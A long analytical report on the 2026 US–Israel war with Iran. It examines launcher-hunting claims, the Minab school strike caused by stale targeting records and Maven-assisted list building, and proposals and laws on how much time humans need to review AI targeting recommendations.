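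Decoys could have the same effect, and Iraq's experience makes them an obvious choice for Iran. But public accounts of the 2026 war do not seem to document any, so for now this is a guess based on earlier wars.

The two sides may also have started from different totals. The US official's pre-war total would have been higher if it included launchers for shorter-range missiles. For Iran to have lost 300 launchers and kept 75%, it would have needed 1,200 at the start, more than two and a half times the Israeli estimate. Different starting totals are therefore unlikely to explain the whole discrepancy, though a smaller difference could explain part of it.

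The official replies do not help choose between these explanations. President Trump said in May that Iran had 18 or 19% of its missiles left, and in June he put the figure at 22%, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Hits Iran Radar Sites; Trump Says Missile Arsenal Down to 22%* (2026). A White House spokeswoman told The New York Times that anyone who thought Iran had rebuilt its military was "delusional or a mouthpiece" for the Revolutionary Guard. Trump's figures are for missiles, and none of the published responses gives a competing number of launchers.

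The fall in Iranian fire does not establish how many launchers were destroyed either. The United States said that launches had dropped by almost 90% in the first four days. If Israel had destroyed 60% of the launchers, the rest must have been firing at about a quarter of their earlier rate. Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment suggested to Bloomberg that Iran was saving its launchers and relying more on drones. Fear can also reduce launches without any launcher being destroyed, as it did in 1991. An Israeli security source told CTech that during the June 2025 war, the sound of a drone overhead could keep an Iranian crew inside.

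Estimates of Iran's missile stockpile have also been unreliable. In early April, Israeli ministers heard that Iran had only 300 to 400 ballistic missiles left, according to Ynet's *Iran still has half its missile launchers despite weeks of strikes*. In November, US officials estimated 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, though that figure may include types the Israeli briefing left out. Iran can build about 50 ballistic missiles a month, far too few to explain the difference. Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst of Iran's military, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Iran still has thousands of missiles despite war, US intelligence says* that such estimates can be "extremely low confidence" even with all the classified information.

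Secretaryrofdefenserock goes too far in concluding that the 2026 campaign largely repeated the failure of 1991. Even if 75% of 470 launchers survived, Iran lost more than 100, and videos from both the attackers and Iranians on the ground show destroyed launchers. After the 1991 campaign, nobody could confirm that a single launcher had been destroyed. The comparison fits the attackers' claims better than the strikes, since in both wars they announced much more damage than later evidence supported.

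The dispute is limited evidence of how well people checked targets before the strikes. A launcher that Iran digs out or repairs was correctly identified, so more time to check it would have changed nothing. Only strikes on decoys and other vehicles were identification errors, and these could account for anywhere from none of the missing 182 launchers to a large share of them.

### Strikes since the ceasefire

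The hunt continued after the ceasefire of April 2026. Ceder (2026) reports in *US launches ‘self-defense’ strikes against Iran amid ongoing ceasefire* that on 25 May US forces struck missile launch sites and boats that they said were trying to lay mines. The military described the strikes as self-defence. The two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on 18 June, but fighting has flared up repeatedly since July. In August, US forces hit two launchers on Larak Island that were loaded with rockets carrying sea mines, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US military says it destroyed Iranian drone boat trying to lay mines*.

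On 17 November, US jets struck a Revolutionary Guard launch site on Qeshm Island after a drone attack on facilities used by US forces in Bahrain. The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026) notes that no official account of damage or casualties was available, and that the United States has carried out a series of limited, unannounced strikes since early September. These strikes are far less frequent than those of March, so staff should have more time to check each one, but the secrecy makes it even harder to find out whether they use that time.

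Iran is adding launchers. In November it showed one that it said could fire two liquid-fuelled missiles, according to JC Post's *Iran strikes 3 oil tankers as it shows off new missile launchers* (2026). If launcher crews have to fuel both missiles in the open, a drone will have longer to find them and its operators will have longer to check the target. If the crews can fuel both under cover, a reviewer who waits too long will allow two missiles to be launched instead of one.

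### What it costs to wait

If a drone crew holds fire to check a launcher, the launcher may fire at a city. In June 2025, Iranian attacks killed 28 people in Israel, even though air defences stopped about 86% of the ballistic missiles. These figures come from United with Israel, a campaign site that cites Israeli officials. By the 14th day of the 2026 war, Iran's attacks had killed 12 Israelis, and Israeli hospitals had admitted more than 2,975 people, according to Fox News.

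Iran had by then fired at least 789 ballistic missiles at the whole region. If about a third of them were aimed at Israel, which is only a guess, each killed about 0.05 people there on average. That average leaves out the wounded and counts deaths from drones as if missiles had caused them. A single missile can also kill far more people than the average, as when one Scud killed 28 in Dhahran in 1991.

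We can use this figure to compare two simple policies for 100 cues. Under the first, the crew strikes at once, and each strike on a wrong vehicle kills two civilians. Under the second, the crew waits until the launcher fires, so it never hits a wrong vehicle, but every real launcher fires one missile, and one in five launchers escapes and fires three more. All the numbers except the 0.05 are invented. The last column assumes that the defenders have run out of interceptors. Since only about one in seven missiles got through in June 2025, it treats each missile as seven times as deadly.

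| Share of cues that are launchers | Killed by striking at once | Killed by waiting for the launch | Killed by waiting, without interceptors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 4 | 28 |
| 95% | 10 | 8 | 53 |
| 99% | 2 | 8 | 55 |

When half of the cues are wrong, waiting to check saves many lives, even if the city has no missile defences. When 95% of the cues are right, striking at once is much better if the city has no missile defences and about equal to waiting if it has good ones. A cue at a tunnel mouth may be as reliable as those in the bottom two rows of the table, while a cue from a container lorry on a highway is far less reliable than those in the top row.

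The US military used more than 1,300 Patriot interceptors in the war, more than two years' production at the 2025 rate. Each missile fired by a launcher left unstruck can use up interceptors that the defenders will need later, so waiting does more harm as the war goes on. CTech reports that the munitions Israeli drones fired at missiles on the ground were much cheaper than the interceptors.

In practice, strike crews have a better option than the two in the table. They can check while the launcher sets up and strike before it fires. If the launcher needs ten minutes to set up and the weapon needs three to reach it, they can check for seven minutes without giving the launcher time to fire. If they check for an eighth, the missile may be launched. But they don't know exactly when the launcher's crew will fire, and the ten minutes may turn out to be eight. They do get some warning, because the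 launcher's crew has to raise the missile and move away before firing. While the missile is still lying flat on the truck, there is time to look again at the house next to it.

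## The school in Minab: a fast campaign and an old target record

US cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. The strike killed more than 150 people, most of them children. A drone crew that finds a missile launcher may have only minutes to check it before it fires or drives away. The school, however, was a fixed building that had been open for about ten years, and anyone with recent satellite images could have seen what it was.

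### How part of a naval base became a school

The school stood beside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, in a building that had once been part of the compound. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites satellite images, analysed by Amnesty International, that show the building inside the compound's perimeter until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016.

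Later images made the change of use easier to see. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the newspaper, reports that the school had its own walls and entrances by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that a UN fact-finding mission also pointed to murals, school signs and a satellite image that appears to show children in the courtyard before the strike. The school also had a website.

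It is less clear whether the base next door was still active. Minab's mayor said the military had moved out about 15 years earlier, while the research group Forensic Architecture described the naval headquarters there as probably administrative.

Banafsheh Zand, an Iranian-American journalist, told Fox News that the school served the children of the Guards' naval personnel, and she accused Iran of using them as shields. Putting a school next to a base does expose children to a strike on the base. But the UN mission concluded that the missiles were aimed at the school building itself, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. If so, the missiles hit their intended target, and planners had misidentified the building.

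### The missiles and the dead

Forensic Architecture timed the first explosions at about 11:22 a.m. Staff had decided to close the school about 20 minutes earlier, after hearing of attacks on Tehran. They were calling parents to collect their children, and some parents died at the school.

Amnesty International (2026) examined video and missile remnants and concluded that the weapon was probably a US-made Tomahawk cruise missile. Officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation told Bloomberg that two Tomahawks hit the building and its grounds. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, reports that three missiles hit the compound and that between 170 and 264 pupils were present.

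In April, Minab's prosecutor gave a final death toll of 156, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers. Iranian state media have continued to report 168 deaths, and *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), an article for the Arms Control Association, gives a figure of over 170. Bloomberg's count of at least 123 children may include three whose remains searchers never found.

Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) reports that Zand doubted the Iranian figures because only government-linked sources had confirmed them. She also asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school. Amnesty International says that boys and girls both attended and had lessons on separate floors. Her broader complaint is fair, since no independent body has published a full list of the dead, but nothing in the dispute suggests that the true number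 was small.

### An investigation without a published result

Stewart and Ali reported for Reuters, in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, that within a week US military investigators thought US forces were probably responsible. On 11 March The New York Times described the military's preliminary finding that US forces had hit the school on the basis of outdated targeting data. According to Klare, the fault was that US intelligence maps did not show that part of the base had long ago become a school.

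Two days later Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. Officials told Bloomberg in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon has not released it.

A separate intelligence review seems to have stalled. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* relays a July CNN report about the delay. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026) also cites CNN and adds that the Pentagon had put off the final phase for months.

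The United States has published no conclusion and has not publicly accepted responsibility. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said that nobody had attacked the school on purpose, and in July he told Fox News that he doubted anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

The UN mission, which reported in September, is the only official body to have published findings. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to update the targeting databases and confirm that the building was a military objective "went beyond mere negligence". The mission interviewed 73 people and used satellite images, video and expert advice. It could not try anyone, and its standard of proof, "reasonable grounds to believe", is lower than a criminal court's. The White House and the State Department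 rejected the report.

Iran said in November that it had begun legal proceedings in the United States and four European countries, according to Sputnik's *Iran Launches Legal Action Against US Over Deadly Minab School Strike* (2026), which cites Iranian state television.

### A record nobody corrected

US intelligence had identified the site as a military compound years before the war, and the school was still classified that way when staff drew up the target list. Two people familiar with the strike told The Washington Post that intelligence had labelled the building a factory or an arms depot. These labels were all wrong by 2026, and no published document shows which one the planners saw.

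The information was therefore at least nine years old, counting from the wall. Nobody has published how long anyone spent checking this target. Staff could have checked the site at any time in those years, but the administration's demand in late February for an overwhelming first blow shortened the time they had to finalise targets.

More time with the same record would have helped little, because nothing in it suggested that the building was a school. With a newer satellite image, an analyst might have needed only a few minutes to notice a football pitch and a separate entrance. An image from 2018 would have been recent enough.

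The United States also had the information it needed. Officials told Bloomberg that an analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main intelligence database used for targeting. Something similar apparently happened in Kapisa in 2007, when word of civilians in a house did not reach the people ordering the strike.

There may have been a more direct warning. According to *US ignored intelligence warnings before triple-tap strike on Minab school* (2026), from the Iranian state outlet Press TV, CNN reported in July that senior commanders had bypassed database warnings that intelligence on targets in Iran was out of date. If CNN is right, haste becomes a much more plausible cause, because such a warning shows staff which records to check, and someone under pressure to finish a list has an obvious reason to dismiss it. But if the database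 attached the same warning to hundreds of records, it would have been little help in picking out the Minab record.

Forensic Architecture argues that US forces also had a chance to reconsider on the day of the attack. Iranian outlets began reporting an attack on a school at 1:47 p.m., and further strikes hit the area at about 2:30. The reports came too late to save the children killed in the first strike, but the roughly 40 minutes that followed were enough time for US forces to stop and find out what had gone wrong.

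### What is known about AI's part

US records already listed the site as a military compound, so no image-recognition model had to find it. The available evidence does not suggest that software discovered this target.

Officials told Bloomberg that staff entered the record into Maven with other potential targets, and that it became one of the recommended targets for the first day. Maven also cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. These statements come from anonymous officials describing an unreleased investigation, but the officials were directly involved in it, and their account is the most detailed available.

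Klare's article shows how easily accounts of AI's role become confused. Klare calls AI's role in the strike "unclear", but then says that the school had been on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Both statements could be true. Software can assemble and rank a list from entries that people wrote years earlier, and such a list could be called "AI-generated" even if the mistake in it came from one of those entries.

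We still don't know whether Maven's ranking moved the site up the list, or whether planners would have chosen a Revolutionary Guards naval site anyway. They probably had reason to, since the Guards' navy was a high priority for Central Command. No one has shown whether a language model helped select the school, or whether a person looked at a recent picture before approving the strike.

NDTV's *"Will Find You": Iran Threatens 2 US Officers Who "Ordered" Minab Attack* (2026) reports that a former CIA director said at a conference in November that a human had made the decision with help from AI in targeting. He qualified the remark with "I believe". NDTV presents it as a rejection of reports that blamed overreliance on AI, but people who make the final decision can still trust the software too much.

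The officials described one way this may have happened. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence behind a target. It is not clear why. Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data" or for identifying gaps in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

If so, this was automation bias even though no algorithm made a wrong recommendation. Staff only had to believe that someone or something else had already checked the record. CNN's report of database warnings is hard to reconcile with this account, because staff who were waiting for a flag should have noticed one. The warnings may have appeared in the database but not on the Maven screen, or the people who saw them may not have been the ones who relied on Maven.

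### How many stale records a long list contains

To strike more than 1,000 targets in a day, planners have to reuse records that already exist, and each one may have gone out of date. If a share *p* of the records is stale, and each record is stale independently of the others, the chance that a list of *n* targets contains at least one is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

A record is stale here if the building it describes has since become civilian. Both rates in the table are invented, and so is the figure of 15 minutes for an analyst to compare a fresh image with the record. At that pace, checking all 1,000 records takes 250 analyst hours.

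| | 1% of records stale | 0.1% of records stale |
|---|---|---|
| Stale records expected in a list of 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| Analyst hours for each stale record on the list | 25 | 250 |
| Stale records left if the check catches 90% | 1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one is left | 63% | 10% |

Even a database that is 99.9% accurate will probably put at least one civilian building on a list this long. The check greatly reduces the danger but does not remove it.

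The work is modest for a force that can launch 1,000 strikes in a day. Twenty-five analysts could do it in one ten-hour shift. Some accurate records would also raise questions, and if 50 of them needed two more hours each, the total would be 350 hours. At the lower rate, analysts would find at most one school, on average, in the original 250 hours, which is about six weeks of work for one analyst.

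Satellites would also have to collect new images, and clouds or competing requests could delay some. But if a building changed years ago, an archived image would be enough to show the change. Planners could start with the oldest records and those for sites next to houses, without waiting for a complete set of new images.

No one outside the military knows the real rate. One confirmed case among the first day's targets would be roughly consistent with a rate of 0.1%, but nobody has published a survey of the other targets. Klare notes that The New York Times and other outlets reported the destruction of more civilian facilities, but those strikes may have had different causes.

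If planners struck the same 1,000 targets at 50 a day, the list would contain just as many stale records, but checking each day's targets would take only 12.5 analyst hours. Planners would also have time to learn from a mistake. Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that US forces had hit the school. At 50 strikes a day, they could have reviewed the other 950 records before the next morning. On 28 February, many of the other strikes were already over or under way by the time they knew.

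The military case for striking so much at once was to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond. If Iran expects a base to be hit, it may also empty it first. This is a good reason to launch the missiles together, but it does not explain why the records had to go unchecked until the last few days. A fixed site can be on a target list for months before a war, and analysts can check it at any time during those months.

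### The missing civilian-harm staff

The Pentagon had teams whose work might have exposed the error. The Biden administration built them up after the 2021 drone strike in Kabul to reduce civilian harm. They mapped the civilian surroundings of a target, assessed who was likely to be there and suggested less dangerous ways to strike it.

Hegseth dismantled most of these teams before the war. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that staffing across several teams fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the Minab site. Officials attributed this partly to the cuts and partly to a decision to leave the group out of planning and operations. Such reviews were not mandatory, but they had become routine in recent years.

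At 15 minutes per record, as in the example, ten people working ten hours a day could check 1,000 records in two and a half days, while one person would need 25. If each record took an hour, the old team of ten would need ten days and the one remaining employee would need 100. Even the larger team might have struggled with a list that planners finalised in a hurry, unless it had started early or checked only the riskiest sites.

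The officials said it was unclear whether such a review would have raised questions about the school. A proper one probably would have, because mapping the civilian surroundings means looking at recent images of the kind that showed the playground. But a reviewer who relied only on the main database could have repeated its mistake. The cuts removed a good chance of catching the error, but we can't say they caused the strike.

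### An old kind of mistake

Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they called "human error in wartime". History partly supports them. In 2003, long before Maven, the United States opened its war in Iraq with a strike on a bunker that did not exist. Armies have long left records uncorrected and put notes in the wrong filing system.

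Human Rights Watch's *Iran: US school attack findings show need for reform, accountability* (2026) draws a different conclusion from the same preliminary finding, arguing that the use of outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. This objection holds whether a person or a program assembled the list, because the law of war requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

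The officials' reply also does not fully account for the software's role. An old human mistake can survive more easily when software moves it through the process in minutes and staff believe the software is checking for mistakes. The hours people used to spend on target lists did not guarantee a careful check, but they gave someone the chance to ask when the last photograph was taken.

Software could do some of this checking. Since the strike, Palantir has added features to Maven that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag reasons to disqualify a target, according to a person familiar with the work. The person said the features had already caught some anomalies. To flag the school in Minab, such a tool would have needed either a recent image or access to the separate system that held the analyst's 2019 note.

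## Rules and proposals on time for human review

The planners who left the school in Minab on a target list already had a legal duty to check what the building was. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive. The treaty does not set a minimum time for these steps.

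### What counts as feasible

When Britain ratified the treaty, it declared that "feasible" means practicable or practically possible given all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military ones. The time available is one of those circumstances. A drone crew that has watched a truck raise a missile may have done everything feasible within seven minutes. Planners with months to study a fixed building can do far more, so they must do more to meet the duty.

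Feasibility is harder to judge when the attacker has created the rush. A commander who decides to hit 1,000 targets on the first day has chosen to leave little time to check each one. The duty would mean little if attackers could reduce it by choosing a faster schedule, but the British definition allows for military considerations, and surprise is a real one. One sensible reading is that surprise excuses haste only in checks that nobody could have done earlier. It would excuse a rushed check on whether a family had driven up to the gate that morning, but not on whether a building had become a school nine years before.

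Other articles apply when a target's status is in doubt. Article 50 requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian, and Article 52 requires them to presume that a house, school or other normally civilian object is not in military use. Britain has said that the rule on people applies only when substantial doubt remains after an assessment, and that it does not override commanders' duty to protect their troops.

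Neither presumption helps if nobody has any doubt. A planner whose records list a school as a military compound has no reason to apply the rule about schools.

The United States signed the treaty but never ratified it, though it still accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. Under a July 2023 revision of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, commanders must presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives. Earlier editions had denied that customary law contained such a presumption. Israel has not joined the treaty either, and Iran signed it but has not ratified it.

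### Directive 3000.09 and its missing number

The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, last reissued in January 2023. It requires reviews to ensure that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not define "appropriate" or set a minimum time. Jacqueline Viteznik argues in *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, an essay from the US advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, that an operator could therefore comply by approving a recommendation after only scanning it.

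The standard is vague for a reason, since shooting down a rocket calls for a different amount of judgement than bombing a house. But it is so flexible that a reviewer with 45 seconds per target cannot use it to demand more time.

The directive covers autonomous weapons, which once activated can select and engage targets without further human intervention, and semi-autonomous weapons, for which a person selects the targets. A weapon that cues targets to its operator is semi-autonomous. Maven is a separate platform that recommends targets for many weapons, and the directive has no rules specifically for that kind of software. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

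In June, Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* that the president had told the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. A presidential memorandum released that month gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg article. That deadline passed by the end of September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive. It may have changed the policy without announcing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

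In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and their use of a separate set of six guidelines for responsible AI. The guidelines call for verification and real-time monitoring, among other things. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements did not align with the guidelines, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system once it was in use. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

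### Software that acts first

The April doctrine is a new edition of the joint targeting manual, whose last public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg obtained the text. In a chapter on the future, the Joint Staff describes current systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions" and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The Joint Staff adds that the speed of future war and adversaries' advances in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

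Elsewhere the manual warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. The official's statement and the chapter can both be true, because the official was describing present systems and the chapter describes possible future ones.

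If monitoring means that people have only a veto, the change would affect who suffers when a check is rushed. Suppose software makes 100 recommendations and 80 are right. Reviewers are always right when they finish a check, but they finish only some of the checks in time.

| | Real targets struck | Real targets missed | Wrong targets struck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person must approve, 60% of checks finished | 48 | 32 | 0 |
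| Person can only veto, 60% finished | 80 | 0 | 8 |
| Person must approve, 20% finished | 16 | 64 | 0 |
| Person can only veto, 20% finished | 80 | 0 | 16 |

A commander will notice missed targets and want to fix the shortage of time, but strikes on the wrong targets may stay hidden for years. The zeros make the approval system look better than it would be in practice, because reviewers who miss most of the targets will be pressed to approve strikes without finishing the check.

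### Five seconds

ARI wants Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's lethal recommendation and the strike. Commanders could waive the delay for operational need, provided Congress is notified. The rule would exempt defences against projectiles already in flight, such as the Trophy system, which protects vehicles from rocket-propelled grenades within milliseconds.

In its longer policy paper, ARI takes the number mainly from a 2017 laboratory study of drivers taking back control from an automated car. Drivers who had less than about three seconds could not form even a minimal understanding of the traffic around them. Their understanding kept improving until about seven seconds and then levelled off. But the drivers had to notice where other cars were, whereas a reviewer may have to decide whether a container lorry hides a missile. After seven seconds, the reviewer may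 learn nothing more from the picture and still need to find out where the lorry came from.

The upper limit rests on a weaker comparison. ARI cites research in which people found it much harder to identify friendly forces when position updates arrived about ten seconds late, and concludes that waiting longer than that can have real drawbacks. But that research concerned delayed information, while the proposal concerns time spent checking, and a reviewer who watches live video for 30 seconds still sees a current picture.

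ARI also cites the British Tornado that a Patriot battery destroyed in 2003, when the operator had less than ten seconds. It concedes that a five-second rule might not have prevented this. The face-matching experiment supports that concession, since wrong advice misled many people even after they had looked for five seconds. The Israeli officer who spent 20 seconds on each name took four times as long as the rule would require.

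A larger gap is that the wording requires five seconds to pass but does not require the reviewer to spend them on one target. If software presents ten recommendations at once, an operator can wait five seconds and approve all ten, with an average of half a second of attention for each. If the rule instead guaranteed each target five seconds of one person's undivided attention, a reviewer could approve at most 720 targets an hour. Approving the 1,000 an hour that the US Army has imagined would then require two commanders instead of one.

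The five-second delay would matter little when the target is a missile launcher, though ARI takes seriously the objection that it would cede speed to China or Russia. In the earlier example, a drone crew that finds a launcher arriving at a prepared site has about seven minutes for checking, and five seconds is about 1% of that. A launcher fleeing at half a mile a minute would get about 70 metres further in that time, still within view of a drone following it. During the final countdown, a strike would come too late to stop the missile even without the delay.

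So the rule would impose little burden, but it would have changed almost none of the decisions in this report, because nearly all of them took longer than five seconds. Its main effect would be to require someone to justify an exception for any weapon that fires without a human decision. ARI makes the same point and calls time a necessary but insufficient condition for oversight.

Its second proposal might catch more errors. Before the Pentagon could buy an AI system, the maker would have to document the system's training data, its known failure modes and the settings where it should not be used. A reviewer in the Philippines, for example, would then know that the model had been trained to recognise people in dusty Afghan terrain.

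### Fewer checks when the machine is confident

A fixed delay treats an obvious tank and an ambiguous lorry alike. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff of the US Army War College, proposes varying the human checks instead. It considers a war against a major power, in which satellites and software might produce thousands of detections within seconds. If an analyst had to inspect each one, a backlog would form.

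They would manage it with a fuzzy logic controller, which applies rules using graded terms such as "low", "moderate" and "high" instead of sharp cut-offs. Its inputs are the AI's confidence at each stage, the commander's tolerance for risk on that mission, the choice of weapon and the likelihood of hitting civilians or friendly troops. A detection can skip the analyst if confidence is high and the commander accepts more risk, but it must wait for a person to verify it if confidence is low. Only a person can make the final decision to fire.

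In an example with invented numbers, ten analysts who spend a minute on each of 1,000 detections need 100 minutes. If they don't have to check 800 of those detections, they can finish the other 200 in 20 minutes, or spend five minutes on each and still finish in 100. The extra time helps with the hard cases, provided that the software can identify them.

The confidence score is a poor guide to this. A neural network usually calculates it with the softmax function, which turns a raw score $z_i$ for each type of object into a share of the total:

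$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a network can classify objects only as launchers, tankers or tanks, and gives an object raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. Its confidence that the object is a launcher is 94%. If snow lowers all three scores by three points, the object matches every type less well, but the confidence is still 94% because it depends only on the differences between the scores. A crane that resembles none of the three can also be classified as a launcher with high confidence if it looks slightly more like a launcher than like the others.

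If 95% of the 800 unchecked detections are right, 40 false ones reach the officer who authorises the strike. If only 25% are right, 600 false ones reach the officer. Accuracy was 25% in a US Air Force test, although the program's own estimate was 90%. The officer may also assume that an analyst has looked at the detections, so the screen should at least show which steps a person has checked.

Lowrance and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers often fail on images unlike their training data. They recommend that analysts also search some of the raw images without cues from the AI, to find what it missed. Analysts could also inspect a random sample of the detections that skipped the queue, to measure the AI's false alarms. The commander could then set the controller using the error rate measured in that week's weather, which is better evidence than the software's confidence scores.

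### Bills in Congress

Senators introduced several bills on military AI in May and June 2026. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) compares six of them and finds that most require human judgement but do not specify how much time, information or independence a reviewer needs.

Some provisions would still affect the check. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for additional review, a simpler version of the War College idea. Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, and if those records included times, investigators could find out how long people had spent on the check. Elissa Slotkin's bill would allow a waiver for a lethal autonomous weapon only if, among other conditions, its error rate were no higher than that of trained human operators. That test is sensible provided the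 comparison uses difficult targets, since results from easy ones, such as tanks in an open desert, would be misleading.

Parts of these bills went into the Senate's draft of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy law. Section 1647 would cover AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons, so it would plausibly apply to Maven. Commanders or operators would have to be able to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force, ensure that it is lawful and understand the context in which the weapon operates. Because of the "or", someone who can only veto an attack could meet the first of these requirements. The draft would also require training in how to question and override the software, and would ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without appropriate human judgement. The ban could not be waived.

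The House version is looser, but its Section 1524 would order the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 to cover AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The directive would then cover decision-support systems, which it now leaves out, though the Pentagon would still write the details.

None of this is law. The House passed its version 216 to 212 on 22 July, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). A motion to take up the bill failed in the Senate on 14 July, which War on the Rocks' *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight* attributes to Democrats protesting against the war with Iran. Negotiators were still working on a compromise in late November, according to Huber's *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (2026).

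If they fail, both bills expire on 3 January 2027 and work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. Jack Reed, who co-wrote the bill on which much of Section 1647 is based, is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee.

### The talks in Geneva

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified. They decide by consensus, so any one country can block an agreement. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed starting negotiations on binding rules. The United States and Russia seemed likely to oppose the proposal, according to The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026).

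The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts has two years to "elaborate" an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a significant achievement. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, which 163 states had called for at the General Assembly in October. Campaigners blame Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press article on WFTV.

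The experts already have a draft to work from. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes this July text, which would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and which includes measures to preserve human judgement and control. But the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets themselves, so a future agreement might do little about systems like Maven or Lavender, where a person approves each target, however quickly.

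The ICRC wants to add two limits on what autonomous weapons may attack. One would ban weapons triggered by a person's presence, and the other would restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to ordinary service. Unlike a tank, which is always military, the bus is a lawful target only while it carries them. Earlier drafts included the second limit, but the negotiators removed it.

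### Losing to an enemy without a human gate

Supporters of faster targeting argue that any required human approval, or human gate, will lose to an enemy that has none. Two artillery batteries that detect each other at the same moment show why. Suppose each takes about a minute to fire, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds, and the first to fire wins. If one side adds *h* seconds for a human check, its chance of firing first is

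$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{-h}{20\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With no extra delay the chance is 50%. A five-second check lowers it to 43%, a 30-second check to 14% and a one-minute check to 2%. The guns that survive then turn on someone else, so the side that checks for a minute could lose most of its artillery and, with it, the towns the guns were defending.

ARI calls jamming the strongest operational case for autonomy. If the enemy cuts the link between a drone and its operator, a drone that needs approval is useless, while one that can act alone can continue its mission. But without the link, nobody can call off a mistaken strike.

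This argument fits targets that can attack before a person finishes checking them, such as incoming missiles, gun batteries in a duel and attack boats closing on a ship. It partly fits a missile launcher. It does not fit a barracks, a family home or a school, because a building cannot fire or move during the review. Even in a duel, speed helps only if the target is real. A battery that fires at a decoy wastes ammunition and reveals its own position, and ARI warns that enemies can study a predictable system and feed it inputs designed to fool it.

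### Judgement before the cue

A second school of thought accepts the need for speed but puts the human judgement earlier, because an operator with five seconds can add very little. A commander with a week can decide which kinds of object forces may attack, where and for how long, and lawyers and people who know the area can take part. The machine or the operator then only has to establish whether an object falls within those rules. Supporters can fairly say that this is a more serious use of human judgement than pressing an approval button.

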